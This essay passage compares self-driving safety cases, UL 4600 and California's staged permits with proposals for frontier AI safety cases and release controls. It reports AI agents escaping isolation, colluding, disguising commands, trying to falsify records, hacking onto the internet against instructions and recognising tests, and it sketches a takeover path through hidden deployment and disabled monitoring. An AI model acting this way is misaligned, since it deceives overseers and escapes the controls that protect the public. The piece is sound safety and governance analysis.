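San Francisco could treat its power outage as a precursor too. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) quotes Koopman: "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." The city could estimate how many ambulances a stalled robotaxi fleet would delay if an earthquake cut the power, damaged the phone network and injured thousands of people.

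### Are the AI incidents of 2026 precursors?

The Hugging Face attack looks like a precursor in the ordinary sense of the word. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the attack's independent investigators, lists several barriers that failed. The agents got around the isolation meant to separate them, worked together on the open internet, and tried to falsify records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents disguised commands as something else. The investigators did not see the agents succeed in altering old records, but they can't rule out that this happened later.

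Cotra writes that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. This is a judgement about how many of the ingredients were present, not a claim that a takeover had a 50% chance of following. Her account of what might come next could serve as a first draft of a fault tree. In it, agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, disable the monitoring, recruit newer models, gain control of the company's AI development, and finally seize power over governments or armed forces.

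If each of those five steps had a 10% chance of success once the one before it had succeeded, the whole sequence would have a one in 100,000 chance. At 80% each, it would be 33%. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these figures. A nuclear analyst can look up how often a type of generator fails to start, but no such records exist for AI agents trying to disable a company's monitoring. Generator failure rates also stay useful for years, whereas a new AI model may be much better at every step than its predecessor.

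Developers could measure some of the missing probabilities by placing agents in a copy of the company's network, telling them to disable the monitoring, and counting how often they succeed. This would not show how often the agents would try to disable it without being told.

To find out why an agent misbehaved, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is close to the question nuclear analysts ask about a failed generator. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

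Analysts also need to hear about nearly all the precursors before they can add up the risk. American nuclear plants must report a wide range of faults to the regulator. For AI, most known cases come from developers and testers who looked for them and chose to publish. The missing cases may be the most worrying, because an agent that hid its actions well would leave no incident to report. Cotra says the Hugging Face agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and she doubts people will get another warning as clear.

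Analysts therefore can't yet estimate the probability of catastrophe from these incidents, but they can compare which barriers failed and which held. In AISI's most serious case, the barrier that held was a software maintainer's refusal to accept the malicious code. At Hugging Face, the agents got into the target's systems. If agents in a later incident also kept a hidden copy of themselves running, they would have got past a barrier that, as far as anyone knows, held in July 2026.

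Containment is useful even without good probability estimates. A developer can disconnect agents from the internet and from each other, and limit how many run at once. But unlike a molten reactor core, a capable agent may search its containment for weak points. The agent's misbehaviour and the failure of its containment are then not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of both happening. To test the margin, a developer could first have people and programs that are better at hacking than the agent try to break out. If they succeed within a day, the containment has no margin for a more capable model.

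## Can a self-driving safety case serve as a template for frontier AI?

Developers can't yet calculate the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, but they still have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Robotaxi companies face a similar decision before a release, when their cars have driven too few miles for crash statistics to show whether they are safe enough. The companies set out their reasons for releasing the cars in a safety case, and some AI researchers and developers now want to do the same for AI systems.

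A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact, and an argument explains why that fact supports the claim.

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent claims that its agents can't pay out more than $20,000 a day. Its evidence is a test in which hundreds of copies of the agent tried to exceed the limit and the payment server stopped them all. The argument is that every refund goes through that server. If the retailer has forgotten an older payment system that the agents can also reach, the test result is still correct but no longer supports the claim. Safety engineers call a reason for doubt like this a defeater. They can answer it with more evidence, fix the system or narrow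 the claim.

No single test can support a claim about a whole car or model, so engineers split the claim into subclaims, and split those again, until each is narrow enough to test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It stresses that engineers should start the case when development begins and keep revising it until the system goes out of use.

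### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary standard for products that operate without human supervision. It concentrates on driverless cars and excludes driver assistance. It covers machine learning, hardware, maintenance, and the people who support the cars on the road. It requires a cybersecurity plan but leaves most details to other standards.

Most of the standard consists of prompts, which are lists of things for the safety case to consider, such as unusual weather, emergency vehicles and people who break traffic rules. It doesn't prescribe a design or a set of tests. A developer must address every mandatory prompt, may skip a "required" one only if it doesn't fit the product, and must give a written reason for skipping a "highly recommended" one. The "recommended" prompts are optional. The standard also lists pitfalls, which are mistakes that other engineers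 have made.

Lists of prompts are useful because people find it hard to notice what they have left out. But the lists reflect what their writers knew at the time, so a developer can answer every prompt and still miss a new hazard.

UL 4600 sets no numerical pass mark, such as a maximum number of deaths per million miles. The developer has to choose its own criteria and defend them. This lets one standard cover very different products, but it also lets two companies conform while accepting different levels of risk. Conformity is evidence that a company has made a thorough case, but the reader still has to decide whether the company's criteria are strict enough.

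Someone independent of the team that wrote the case has to assess it. The assessor may work for the same company, provided the project's managers can't influence the result.

The standard also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can prove part of the case wrong while the cars are in use. Suppose the case assumes that a car detects a crossing pedestrian late in no more than one encounter in 10,000. A fleet with 200,000 encounters a week should then have at most about 20 late detections. Engineers can count these afterwards, because the pedestrian will usually be visible in earlier images. If they find 45, the assumption is almost certainly false, even if the cars braked hard and hit nobody. The company then has to correct the car or its safety case without waiting for an injury.

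### Waymo's published approach

*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), describes how Waymo makes its safety case. The top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The argument for that claim covers three sources of danger: faults in the vehicle and its equipment, the way the car drives, and problems in running the service, such as a passenger who leaves a door open. To assess whether the case is credible, reviewers work down from the top claim to check that the argument has no gaps, and up from the evidence to check that each result is reliable enough for how the argument uses it.

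The San Francisco power outage shows why a safety case has to cover the service as well as the car. A case could have included excellent evidence that a Waymo can cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, but omitted the necessary subclaim that remote staff can respond quickly when hundreds of cars send requests at once. An indicator based on waiting times would have shown within hours that this subclaim was false.

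The 2023 paper explains how Waymo builds its safety case but doesn't include the complete case, so readers can judge the structure but not most of the evidence. In November 2025, Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. Such an audit is more informative than a company's own assurance, but it mainly checks whether the company has a sound process and follows it. A company can do both and still approve a bad fix. Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July 2026, and by November they were driving into closed lanes again.

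### A claim about a car and a claim about an agent

The easiest way to see how the two kinds of system differ is to compare one claim about each. For the robotaxi, the claim could be that it yields to pedestrians within its operational design domain.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays within its domain | Tests of its map, speed and weather limits | Fog forms faster than the car can react |
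| It notices pedestrians in time | Recorded drives and track tests with dummies | Few people in the recordings use wheelchairs |
| It predicts who may cross | Comparisons with recorded crossings | Children move less predictably than adults |
| It slows or stops in time | Braking tests and simulation | Wet leaves make the road more slippery than the simulator assumes |

The corresponding claim for the agent is that it does not act outside its authorisation.

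| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The authorisation is clear | Several people sort sample actions into permitted and forbidden, and agree | The agent finds an action that nobody considered |
| Outside software blocks the forbidden actions it can recognise | Testers try to get around the checks | A password gives access to more than intended |
| The agent recognises the other limits | Tests with incomplete or confusing instructions | Real instructions are confusing in other ways |
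| It respects those limits even when breaking them would help it finish the task | Test runs and monitored use inside the company | The agent recognises tests and behaves better in them |

The robotaxi's safety case also has gaps, and much of the case concerns neural networks that nobody fully understands. But engineers can define yielding fairly precisely and test each subclaim with the kinds of pedestrian the car will meet. They can also see how to address the defeaters. For example, if the recordings include few wheelchair users, the company can record more of them or recreate such encounters on a track.

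Where outside software enforces the agent's limits, its safety case can be about as strong as the car's. The last subclaim lacks support. Test runs show how the agent behaved in situations testers created, but nobody has a well-supported argument that it will behave the same way when it has a real opportunity to overstep its limits. Tests can expose a model that does so, as OpenAI's internal tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model that passes may have recognised the test. More test runs of the same kind would add evidence but would not supply the missing argument.

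Indicators have a similar weakness, because they count only the misbehaviour that is detected. Suppose the retailer's case assumes that its agent attempts a forbidden refund in at most one conversation in 1,000, or 70 times in a week of 70,000 conversations. If the payment server blocks 120 attempts in a week, the retailer can see that the assumption is false, although it has lost no money. But if only a monitoring model could recognise the misbehaviour, and that model caught half of the attempts, it would report about 60 out of 120. That is below the limit of 70, so the retailer would think its assumption still held.

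### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they don't pose unacceptable risk. This standard is close to Waymo's top claim. The literature on frontier AI safety cases grew quickly after the paper appeared. Clymer and colleagues made a related proposal the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind later included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

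Researchers then tried to write parts of such cases. In 2024, Anthropic published hypothetical sketches, which it said were preliminary and not binding. Researchers at AISI wrote a template for an inability argument, which holds that a model lacks the skill to carry out a serious cyberattack. They also sketched a control argument, which holds that safeguards would prevent a disaster even if the model tried to cause one.

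An inability argument is the easier of the two to test, but it holds only until a model gains the ability. After agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly argue that its most capable models were unable to hack. Developers of such models have to rely on control or on evidence that the model won't try, and both depend on the weak part of the agent's case.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, a centre of safety-case research, argue that the literature on AI safety cases uses the term without following enough of the established practice. They mainly object that it concentrates on the decision to deploy. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step in the argument for its safety. Many AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and rely on testers having found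 nothing seriously wrong with it.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise how some of the arguments work. In one template, evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. That argument is where the developer would have to show that, if a model had the skill, its testers could have got the model to use it. They also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. And they criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about a company's culture apply only to less capable systems, since a company needs good habits more when its system is dangerous and poorly understood.

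The criticism of deployment-only cases is right, but a record of careful development is weaker evidence for an AI model than for an aircraft engine. Engineers know which features keep an engine from breaking apart, but nobody knows which training decisions reliably produce an agent that respects its limits. The record can still expose a problem. If it shows that training rewarded an agent for finishing tasks by forbidden means, the agent's good behaviour in later tests deserves less trust.

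Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, offer a more constructive response. They think that traditional safety cases depend on a stable design and known ways of failing, which frontier models lack. Their paper sorts the parts of a case into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, so that different organisations can use the same terms. It then combines these into templates and patterns for four recurring problems:

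- Developers discover what a model can do only by testing it, so each discovery may require new claims.
- Nobody has a correct answer to compare the system with.
- The model changes after the assessment.
- Someone has to decide whether a measured risk is below an agreed threshold.

One case study concerns an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. The government has no correct scores to check the system's against, but it could argue that the system's scores are no worse than its officials'. That argument would depend on how good the officials were, since the system might reproduce their mistakes.

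The pattern for updates addresses a problem that a robotaxi company rarely has. Waymo controls its own software, but a retailer may build its agent on another company's model, which can change without notice. Lee and colleagues propose linking the safety case to live measurements, having a regulator or accredited outsider check it, and keeping approved versions in a shared registry. These steps would help people notice when a case is out of date, but they wouldn't produce the evidence it lacks.

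Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, places the difficulty earlier in the process, when engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment and state the conditions and intended use that the case covers. Long, a doctoral student in York's safety research community, argues that applying these steps to highly capable AI raises unsolved scientific questions. For example, an agent might write a program and leave it running on someone else's computer. Excluding that program from the system may leave the agent's most dangerous effects out of the case, but if the system includes everything the agent might create, nobody can list what the case has to cover.

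### OpenAI's guidelines and what it has put in force

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, moves the safety case earlier, into training. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

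The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, test the barriers that contain them, and watch for misbehaviour during training. They should also keep records that agents can't alter, and set thresholds for how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. Because the guidelines apply during training, they partly address the complaint that safety cases arrive too late. But they apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover the system's whole life.

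The guidelines also ask for dissent. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists this under "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain how. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run.

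Vetoes work best when the reviewers are likely to notice different things. If each of three reviewers independently has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal gap, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If they all read the same summary and have the same blind spot, that chance stays close to 50%. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to object isn't concentrated at one level of management.

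IT之家 also reports that the managers in charge of a run should be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident response. This gives them a reason to prepare a good case, but it could also tempt them to classify an incident as minor. thezvi wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would make the count a more useful indicator, because a safeguard can work well for months while the agent it restrains becomes more dangerous.

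OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes some of these ideas as current practice. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools.

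According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape through a gap in its internet restrictions. It has also built a system that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure is useful in a safety case because engineers can test it, but it covers only the time between the order and the stop. If a monitor and an employee take ten minutes to notice a problem and give the order, the agent has more than ten minutes to act.

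The November post is less firm about outside scrutiny. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A developer that followed UL 4600 would have to get an independent assessment.

### A document written to persuade

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the basic idea of arguing that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns that people who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do when they search for hazards.

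The loss of a British military aircraft lends some support to her objection. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

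AI companies have even more reason to reach a favourable conclusion, since a delay can lose them customers and their lead over rivals. A long safety case can also look stronger than it is, because a reader who checks the subclaims one at a time may find nothing obviously wrong. If a claim depends on 20 subclaims, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%.

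Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and they call a document that merely approves a decision already made "paper safety". Their reply holds for good safety cases, but Leveson argues that the format makes bad ones likely.

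One way to reduce the bias is to search for defeaters, which are reasons a safety case might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to look for defeaters in their own case and record how they dealt with them. Authors who want the system released may still choose objections they can easily answer, so the search works better when someone else does it.

OpenAI has begun to bring in outsiders. On November 16, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards, and it describes their work as complementing its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company testing four claims:

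1. Training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not lead models to do so.
3. Models have not tried to do so during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about doing so, OpenAI could detect it.

The fourth claim is the most important, because the evidence for the second and third depends on it. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record may mean only that nobody saw what it was doing. It is therefore much better to test the four claims together than separately.

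Apollo may publish unfavourable findings and explain how any deletions OpenAI requests affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi considers the four organisations good choices, but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

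Indicators are the best protection against a persuasive but mistaken safety case, because they test it against events its authors don't control. But the authors choose the measurements and thresholds, and could make them so lenient that nothing ever triggers an alarm. An assessor should therefore agree the thresholds before the system goes into use. With those protections, a safety case is probably better than a decision with no written reasons, since critics can at least see which step they disagree with.

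### Which parts of UL 4600 carry over

Developers of frontier AI could adopt several parts of UL 4600 almost unchanged because they aren't specific to vehicles. These include the division into claims, arguments and evidence, the duty to justify skipping any of the standard's prompts, the list of known pitfalls, independent assessment, and indicators linked to particular claims. Developers could also copy the rule that a change to the system requires reviewing every claim it might affect, although for a newly trained model that could be nearly all of them.

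Other parts of the standard need rewriting. The definition of an agent's operating domain has to cover its permissions and tools instead of roads and weather. The standard's prompts about pedestrians and passengers would become prompts about users, people who never chose to deal with the agent, and other agents. Requirements for training data and simulation would have to account for open-ended language and for models that can tell when they are being tested. The standard leaves most of cybersecurity to other standards, but a frontier safety case has to treat deliberate misuse as one of its main concerns.

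Some of UL 4600, such as inspecting brakes and cleaning sensors, has no counterpart for a chatbot. A more serious difference is that a robotaxi company can recall or retire its cars, but a developer can't retrieve the copies of a model once it has published the weights. The developer couldn't support claims about monitoring or repairing the model after release, so its safety case would have to show that the model is safe without either.

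UL 4600 also has no prompts for hazards specific to frontier AI, such as a system that hides its actions, gains a dangerous skill nobody intended, or cooperates with copies of itself. Somebody would have to write those prompts and revise them after each incident. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi, and it could do this work. But a frontier standard would have only a few years of incidents to draw on, whereas UL 4600 could draw on decades of experience with road accidents and safety-critical software.

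## Should frontier AI be released in stages, as robotaxis were?

A safety case can convince a company's managers and still be wrong, so California doesn't let a robotaxi company act on its safety case alone. Two state agencies decide what the company may do next, and either can withdraw its permission.

| Step | What the company may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Drive on public roads with an employee ready to take over | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
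| Driverless testing | Drive with nobody at the wheel | DMV |
| Deployment | Use the cars for more than testing | DMV |
| Paid rides | Charge passengers | California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) |

In April 2026, the California DMV rewrote its part of this sequence (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must now complete 50,000 miles at each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (Mishra, 2026). They also need a structured safety case for their hardware, software and operations (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

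The new rules also cover what happens after a company gets a permit. Police can cite a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and local officials can close an area to the cars in an emergency (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (Used Car News, *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*).

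The CPUC's requirements did not change (Covington, 2026, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*). The CPUC's pilot permits let a company carry passengers without charging them, and its deployment permits allow fares. A company first needs a DMV permit and a passenger safety plan. It must also send the CPUC quarterly reports and copies of the collision and disengagement reports it gives the DMV (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*).

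Meeting the 50,000-mile requirement shows that a company has some experience, but that distance is far too short to show that its cars are safe. Waymo's whole fleet now drives that far in about two hours. By Waymo's baseline for San Francisco, an average human driver would have a 71% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a system with three times the crash rate would still have a 37% chance.

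### States that ask for less

Most of the ten jurisdictions that Ahsan and colleagues compared fall into three groups. Georgia and North Carolina require registration, insurance and the company's own statement that its cars comply with the law. Arizona and Washington also require crash reports and a plan for dealing with the police, but no agency has to approve the cars first. California, Texas, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia require companies to get permission, although one of the paper's tables describes Pennsylvania's system as self-certification. Wyoming only encourages companies to notify the state that they are coming.

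We can't tell from Waymo's record which approach is safer. Its injury rate is lower in Austin than in Los Angeles, and Texas adopted its permit requirement only in 2025. But traffic differs between the two cities, and a company that develops its software under California's rules also uses that software in other states. Permits matter most when a company is less careful or less open with regulators, and California has had such a case.

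### The end of Cruise's driverless service

In August 2023, the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that robotaxis were obstructing firefighters. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

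On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, which is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane. In doing so, it dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

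Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. The DMV says the video the employees showed ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to show the full video but connection problems had probably interrupted it. Nobody had told the officials about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

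The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the complete video on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first step.

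Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every other state. It recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the CPUC's case, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, and the driverless service never returned.

The permit let the DMV take Cruise's cars off the road without first proving that they crashed more often than human drivers. It also let the DMV respond to incomplete disclosure as well as bad driving. But Cruise cars with the same fault kept driving for 22 days after the collision, because the DMV relied on the company for its evidence. If Cruise had been required to hand over the car's recordings automatically after any serious injury, the DMV could have acted much sooner. The suspension also applied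 only in California, and Cruise stopped in other states by choice.

A regulator can allow some uses of a system and ban others. In November 2026, the DMV banned driverless Waymos from freeways but let them continue on ordinary streets. This dealt with the known fault and kept the benefits of the rest of the service.

### From GPT-2 to Astra

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in stages. In February, it published a small version but withheld the largest because it feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation. It published larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two other researchers had published a model of the same size. The delay gave people time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not reverse any of the steps, because anyone could keep a copy of the files.

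Developers now usually keep their most capable models on their own servers, where they can withdraw access. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first offered it to selected organisations, then released a version more widely that refuses advanced hacking requests.

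In November, OpenAI described three stages for its models: research, use by employees and use by the public. These look much like California's steps for robotaxis, but OpenAI makes the decisions itself, whereas robotaxi companies need permits from the state. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the safeguards that its Safety Advisory Group recommends.

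### Where the comparison with robotaxis breaks down

Restricting a robotaxi to San Francisco limits whom it can hit, but someone there with early access to an AI model can use it to defraud people anywhere. Limiting access to trusted users reduces the chance of misuse, but it doesn't limit how many people one user can harm. A company with early access could also run thousands of agents at once. A useful limit therefore has to cover the number of runs and what the agents may do, as well as the number of users.

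California could also order Cruise's cars off the road, whereas no regulator can reverse a release once the developer has published the model's weights.

An AI model can also harm outsiders before its developer releases it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes another case, in which an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Employees can be a danger too, since some use versions without the usual safeguards. California requires a permit for road testing because that is when a car first puts the public at risk, but an agent with access to tools can do so as early as training.

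OpenAI has responded by monitoring models during training and testing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. A developer under pressure from competitors may be tempted to avoid such a substantial expense.

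Finally, AI developers replace their models quickly. Waymo took nearly five years to get from its first California permit for driverless testing to permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became available to paying users on November 17, eleven weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If every model had to go through a long series of stages from the beginning, many would be out of date before they finished. But letting every successor skip the stages would assume that it is no more dangerous than the model it replaces.

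### Who can stop a release?

In the West, the European Commission has the clearest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them by demanding documents, testing models and requiring developers to reduce serious risks. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, and it generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market.

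China comes closer to requiring approval. In practice, companies there must register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public, although the checks focus heavily on political content. In Britain, AISI can test models but has no legal power to block them.

The US government has used informal pressure to stage an AI release. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Only about 20 vetted partners had access until the Commerce Department cleared a wider release in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). The request worked much like a permit, but a company may refuse the next one.

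States can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general says were 80 loss-of-control incidents. A lawsuit can punish a company and force it to change, but it usually begins after the harm has occurred.

### The case for requiring approval

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its taste, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by requiring companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that frontier AI needs a similar rule, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft.

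Under this proposal, a developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training. The developer would have to describe the model, its expected capabilities, and how it would be kept secure. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model met the requirements, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions under which the developer could deploy the model.

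The main argument for requiring approval is that developers know much more about their models than the public does, and they profit from a release while others bear many of the risks. Requiring approval gives developers a reason to produce and share evidence. It also protects a cautious developer from losing customers to a careless one, because both have to pass the same test. *Certified Safe* adds that few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the regulator would have few to review.

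Delay is the most obvious drawback. In the earlier example of a model that saves 10,000 lives a year, a 90-day review during which nobody could use the model would lead to about 2,500 more deaths. The FDA originally had 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. A 180-day review would last more than twice as long as the gap between the two Astra releases. Staged access would reduce the harm from delay by letting the people who benefit most, such as doctors, use the model during the review.

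A regulator may also lack the expertise to judge the evidence. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. AI is harder to assess because there are no established tests for whether a frontier model is safe. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this, listing both the requirements and the experiments among its main challenges. An approval based on weak tests could do harm by giving people false confidence.

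Requiring approval could also protect large companies from competition. If a review costs $20 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Exempting models trained with less computing power would help small developers, but better training methods could eventually make an exempt model dangerous. Large companies may also help write the tests and choose ones that suit their own models.

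These objections are good reasons not to require approval for every update, but they are less convincing for irreversible steps. A regulator that wrongly delays the publication of a model's weights can allow it a month later, but it can't undo a publication it wrongly allowed. For access that a developer can withdraw, it may be enough for the developer to notify the regulator and share the evidence, as long as the regulator has the power to stop the release quickly.

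### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI's November 30 post *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on these limits and relax them as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. This would apply staged permission during development, instead of waiting until release.

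OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly with perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives every correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8. The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

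Perplexity could show that a new model is more capable in general, but not whether it can hack a bank or hide its actions. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is much more directly related to the danger. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen if one did not. California's rules for robotaxis specify all three, even if 50,000 miles is a weak test.

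### An illustrative sequence for an AI agent

The following scheme is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A "serious breach" is a harmful action that an agent takes without permission against an outside person or system.

| Step | Entry test | Limit on exposure | Trigger for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with tools | Expert hackers spend two weeks trying to break out of the training environment and fail | No live internet access | An agent reaches an outside system |
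| Use by employees | 3,000 realistic test runs without a serious breach | 1,000 runs a day | One serious breach, or a serious alert that staff can't explain within 30 minutes |
| Vetted outside users | 30,000 employee runs without a serious breach | 10,000 runs a day, with human approval for payments | One serious breach, or an incident report that omits important facts |
| General access | 300,000 runs by vetted users without a serious breach, and strong resistance to jailbreaks | 100,000 runs a day, rising tenfold after each month without a breach | One serious breach, or a known jailbreak that stays open for more than a day |
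| Published weights | A regulator agrees that the model is safe even if users remove its safeguards | None possible | None possible |

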